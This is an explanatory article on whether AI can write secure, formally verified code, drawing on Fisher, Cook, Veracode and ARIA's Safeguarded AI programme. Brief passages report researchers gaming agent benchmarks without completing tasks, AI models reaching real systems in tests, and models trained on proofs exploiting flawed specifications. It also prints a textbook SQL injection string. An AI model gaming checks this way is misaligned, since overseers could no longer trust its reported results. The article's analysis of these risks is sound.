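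The camera tests in HACMS are a useful precedent because the researchers also assumed that the code inside the partition was hostile and checked that it couldn't get out. But the camera needed only a narrow connection to the rest of the aircraft. People want an AI agent to browse the web, run programs and log in to accounts, and a verified kernel will allow whatever its owners have permitted. A stricter sandbox might have kept AI models away from some of the real systems they reached during tests in the summer of 2026, but it would also have made the models less useful, the trade-off that worried Cook.

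## Can AI write secure code and prove it correct, in her view?

Fisher thinks AI can write secure code and help prove it correct. She thinks AI-written code has mediocre security because AI developers compete on producing code, but not yet on making it safe. She wants a benchmark, a standard test with published scores, to get them to compete on safety too. Since she said this, AI has become much better at finding proofs, but ordinary AI-written code had hardly become safer by July 2026.

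On The Cognitive Revolution, Fisher asked whether language models could write "really, really good code" instead of "eh code". She saw no obstacle in the models themselves. If a company trains a model to write memory-safe code or check inputs, she said, the model is "not going to care". A programmer may dislike a strict language or skip a check to meet a deadline, but a model has neither reason to write unsafe code.

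These two lines of Python, a common programming language, show how training can overlook safety:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

Each line looks up a customer's orders, and both give the same result for a customer called Smith. But if somebody types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the first line retrieves everybody's orders. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The second line sends the name separately, so the database can't treat it as part of the request. Both lines would pass a benchmark that tests only ordinary names.

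The security company Veracode tests models on choices like this one. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test in which each model receives a comment describing a function and has to write it, which it can do safely or unsafely. Veracode's scanner then checks for four kinds of flaw, including SQL injection. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, the same as in earlier rounds. Of the 11 models new that summer, GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Models built for programming were no safer than general ones, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

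This fits Fisher's explanation fairly well. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, at least in the best models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, notes that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems. A model capable of that can surely spot the problem in the first line of Python.

But Veracode sells products that find such flaws, and its test covers single functions, not whole programs. Its average also includes old models, so the average would change slowly even if new models were much better. Models may also have learned insecure patterns from public code. Fisher gives a different cause, though better rewards in training could correct both.

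### Would a benchmark help?

Fisher wants a benchmark that scores AI-generated code on both cybersecurity and formal verification. She expects companies to compete on it as they already do on other benchmarks. She did not say who should run it or how it should weigh different kinds of flaws.

In February 2026, the month Fisher moved to ARIA, RAND published a commentary on how AI benchmarks could make software safer. The public notice names no author, so it is safer to credit the argument to RAND than to her.

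Some security specialists have little faith in such scores. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2026) calls today's security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater". It cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent AI agent benchmarks without completing a single task. *On AI Security* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends a report whose summary objects more broadly that security is a property of a whole system and no single score can capture it.

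The institute is mainly concerned with whether an AI system is itself secure, while Fisher wants to measure the code it writes, an easier task. If the benchmark sets the specification and requires a machine-checked proof, a model has fewer ways to cheat than on a test with a list of expected answers. But the objection about whole systems still applies. The second line of Python above is safe from SQL injection, but it will show Smith's orders to anyone unless another part of the program checks who is asking.

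A benchmark could probably still push companies to stop their models making well-known mistakes. With pass rates near 56%, that would be worth having.

### How a model finds a proof

Fisher said formal methods became practical outside universities when automatic solvers took over much of the hard work. She expects language models to take this automation much further, because many problems in formal methods are about language. Models have little text to learn from in the specialised languages that formal methods use, but a model can write new examples and a checker can confirm which ones are correct.

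Labenz put the whole cycle together:

1. A model proposes a program and a proof that it meets a specification.
2. A checker accepts or rejects the proof. At first it rejects most of them.
3. Developers add the accepted proofs to the training data, so later models succeed more often.
4. Developers also use proofs to judge the code that a model writes in training, and reward it for correct code.

ARIA points out that this doesn't require anyone to trust the AI. The checker can be a small program that experts inspect closely, and it applies the same rules however the model came up with the proof.

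Cook supplied the technical detail. Loops make proofs harder because a program may go round a loop any number of times. To prove that nothing goes wrong, he said, one needs an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and still true after every pass. Suppose a drone's software wipes an old route code from eight places in memory, numbered 0 to 7:

```text
i = 0
while i != 8:
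    code[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

We want to prove that the program never writes outside those eight places. The loop stops only when `i` is exactly 8, so if `i` ever skipped past 8, the program would carry on and wipe memory that belongs to something else. A model might suggest three invariants:

- "`i` is less than 8." This is true at the start, but after the last pass `i` is 8, so the checker rejects it.
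- "`i` is at least 0." This stays true, but it would also allow `i` to be 9, so it doesn't prove what we want.
- "`i` is between 0 and 8." This is true at the start, when `i` is 0. During a pass `i` can't be 8, or the loop would have stopped, so it is between 0 and 7 and the write is safe. Adding 1 gives a number between 1 and 8, so the statement is still true.

The same argument works if we replace 8 with any other length. Cook said that proving the loop eventually stops requires a ranking function, a quantity that falls with each pass and can't fall forever. In this loop, 8 minus `i` is a ranking function.

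For difficult programs, he said, companies often had to hire somebody with a PhD to find these statements. Now a model can suggest them and older tools can check them. Cook said Amazon's teams were very happy with the results, and that models did better when they could see the documentation and the list of expected threats as well as the code.

Maintaining proofs is a problem because programmers constantly change code. Cook said that just renaming a variable might turn a three-second proof search into one that takes 400 seconds or never ends. Fisher mentioned research on updating proofs automatically when a code change doesn't affect the proof's main argument.

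### Replacing the code already in use

Fisher told Labenz that society needs to reward writing good code, discourage writing bad code, and then get people to replace the bad code in critical infrastructure. Her benchmark would help with the first step. She didn't say who should discourage bad code, or how.

For the replacement step, she mentioned TRACTOR, a DARPA programme to translate C automatically into idiomatic Rust, meaning Rust as an experienced Rust programmer would write it. Idiomatic code matters because a crude translation could put everything in sections marked "unsafe" and keep many of C's dangers. She described the programme's aim in one remark and gave no results.

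Cook said that showing two programs are equivalent is one of the easier jobs in formal methods, because the old program serves as the specification. It gets harder when the new version uses a different language or different libraries. An exact copy would also reproduce the old program's mistakes, so where the C version overwrites memory, somebody has to decide what the Rust version should do instead.

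AI can already rewrite fairly large programs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme of the same name, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which might have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that verifying all software may suit well-equipped companies but not most organisations.

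### Results so far

Bursuc and colleagues published a test of verified programming in 2025. ARIA reports that general-purpose models had to write programs that provably met the test's 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a language also popular with mathematicians. The success rates may differ partly because some tools fill in more of the proof automatically. Models have improved a lot since then, so they would probably score higher now. But the test supplied the specifications, and Cook considers writing those the hardest part of the work.

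A more practical example is zlib, a compression library that almost every computer uses. Ammann describes it in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. In early 2026, the team at the Lean FRO, an organisation that develops Lean, used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. The team then proved that compressing a file and decompressing it always returns the original data.

This is impressive for an AI with no special training in proofs, but the theorem covers the new version, not the C version that most computers run. By itself, the theorem also does not cover corrupt files that no compressor produced, which an attacker would be likely to send. A program that did no compression would also satisfy it.

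Another project deals with C code that people already use. Two companies, Galois and Math, Inc., set out to verify the roughly 1,200 lines in the Linux kernel that carry out the WireGuard handshake. WireGuard is software for private network connections, and in the handshake two computers identify each other and agree on keys. Galois' *High Voltage* says Galois would use Rocq, an established proof system, while Math, Inc. would try the same task in Lean. A centre at RAND conceived and paid for the project. At the pace of the seL4 proof, which was written by hand, 1,200 lines would take one person more than a year. The companies hoped to finish in days or weeks. They promised either a proof that the code is memory safe and follows its protocol, or a detailed account of what stopped them.

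Labenz asked whether models of the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generation should be "basically superhuman" at writing secure code on the first attempt. Cook said yes and added that this was already starting to happen. Fisher replied that society still needed to reward good code. Her caution looks wiser so far, since the best model in Veracode's summer results, GPT-5.5, failed almost a third of the time. That result counts against Cook's remark about the present but doesn't test his forecast for the next generation.

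### ARIA's £20 million call

ARIA is now paying for a larger test of these ideas. Ammann explains that Safeguarded AI originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy it only that way. AI then progressed faster than ARIA expected, and international agreement began to seem less likely. The agency moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general tools for proof, and later chose cybersecurity as their first use.

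The change of direction began in late 2025, before Fisher took over, so she isn't solely responsible for it. The programme page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* features a conversation in which she discusses its progress and ambitions with Ammann and David Dalrymple, the programme's previous director. Ammann makes the detailed case for the new direction. Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters is close to Fisher's views and includes the same Year 2000 comparison. In it, Ammann concedes that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument".

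The call opened in May 2026 with £20 million. ARIA planned to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints. Each team builds and verifies something for six weeks, then an independent red team, which has had full view of the work throughout, attacks it for a week. In the last week the builders study the attacks and choose their next target. The short cycle lets ARIA raise its aims as AI improves.

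ARIA has since announced eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The work was due to start on 1 September, so the first red-team attacks should have come in October if the teams kept to schedule. ARIA also opened a further round and was due to tell applicants the outcome on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).

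Even if AI could always write secure code and prove it correct, many cyberattacks would still be possible. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that depend on things like deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers.

### When the specification is wrong

The hardest objection to all this is that a proof is only as good as its specification. Suppose engineers turn the rule that Cook discussed, that all data "at rest" must be encrypted, into this:

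```text
for every record written to disk:
    record = encrypt(key, data)   for some key
```

A program could satisfy the rule while using a key of all zeros or saving the key in a file beside the data. It could also send an unencrypted copy of the data to another company's server, because the rule mentions only this computer's disk. In each case the proof would be valid, but the data would be easy to steal.

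A human engineer would probably understand the rule's purpose, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs may learn whatever satisfies the checker most easily. Fisher is right that a model has no inherent bias toward unsafe code, but training it against a badly written specification could create one.

Cook described a partial remedy, an Amazon product that uses AI to turn a written policy into logic and then shows the user its answers to borderline cases. If an answer looks wrong, the user can say so in ordinary language, and the AI tries again. A similar check might expose the all-zero key, provided someone who understands encryption reviews the cases.

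People can also disagree about whether a flaw is real. Cook said that if you show a suspected bug to three engineers, one will call it a bug and two will say it could never happen. He and Fisher agreed that the way to settle the argument is to build a working attack. ARIA's red team can test specifications the same way, since a successful attack on a verified program reveals a missing requirement or a wrong assumption. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

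Fisher's benchmark would have the same problem. Someone would have to write its specifications, and companies would then train their models to meet those specifications, including any mistakes in them.
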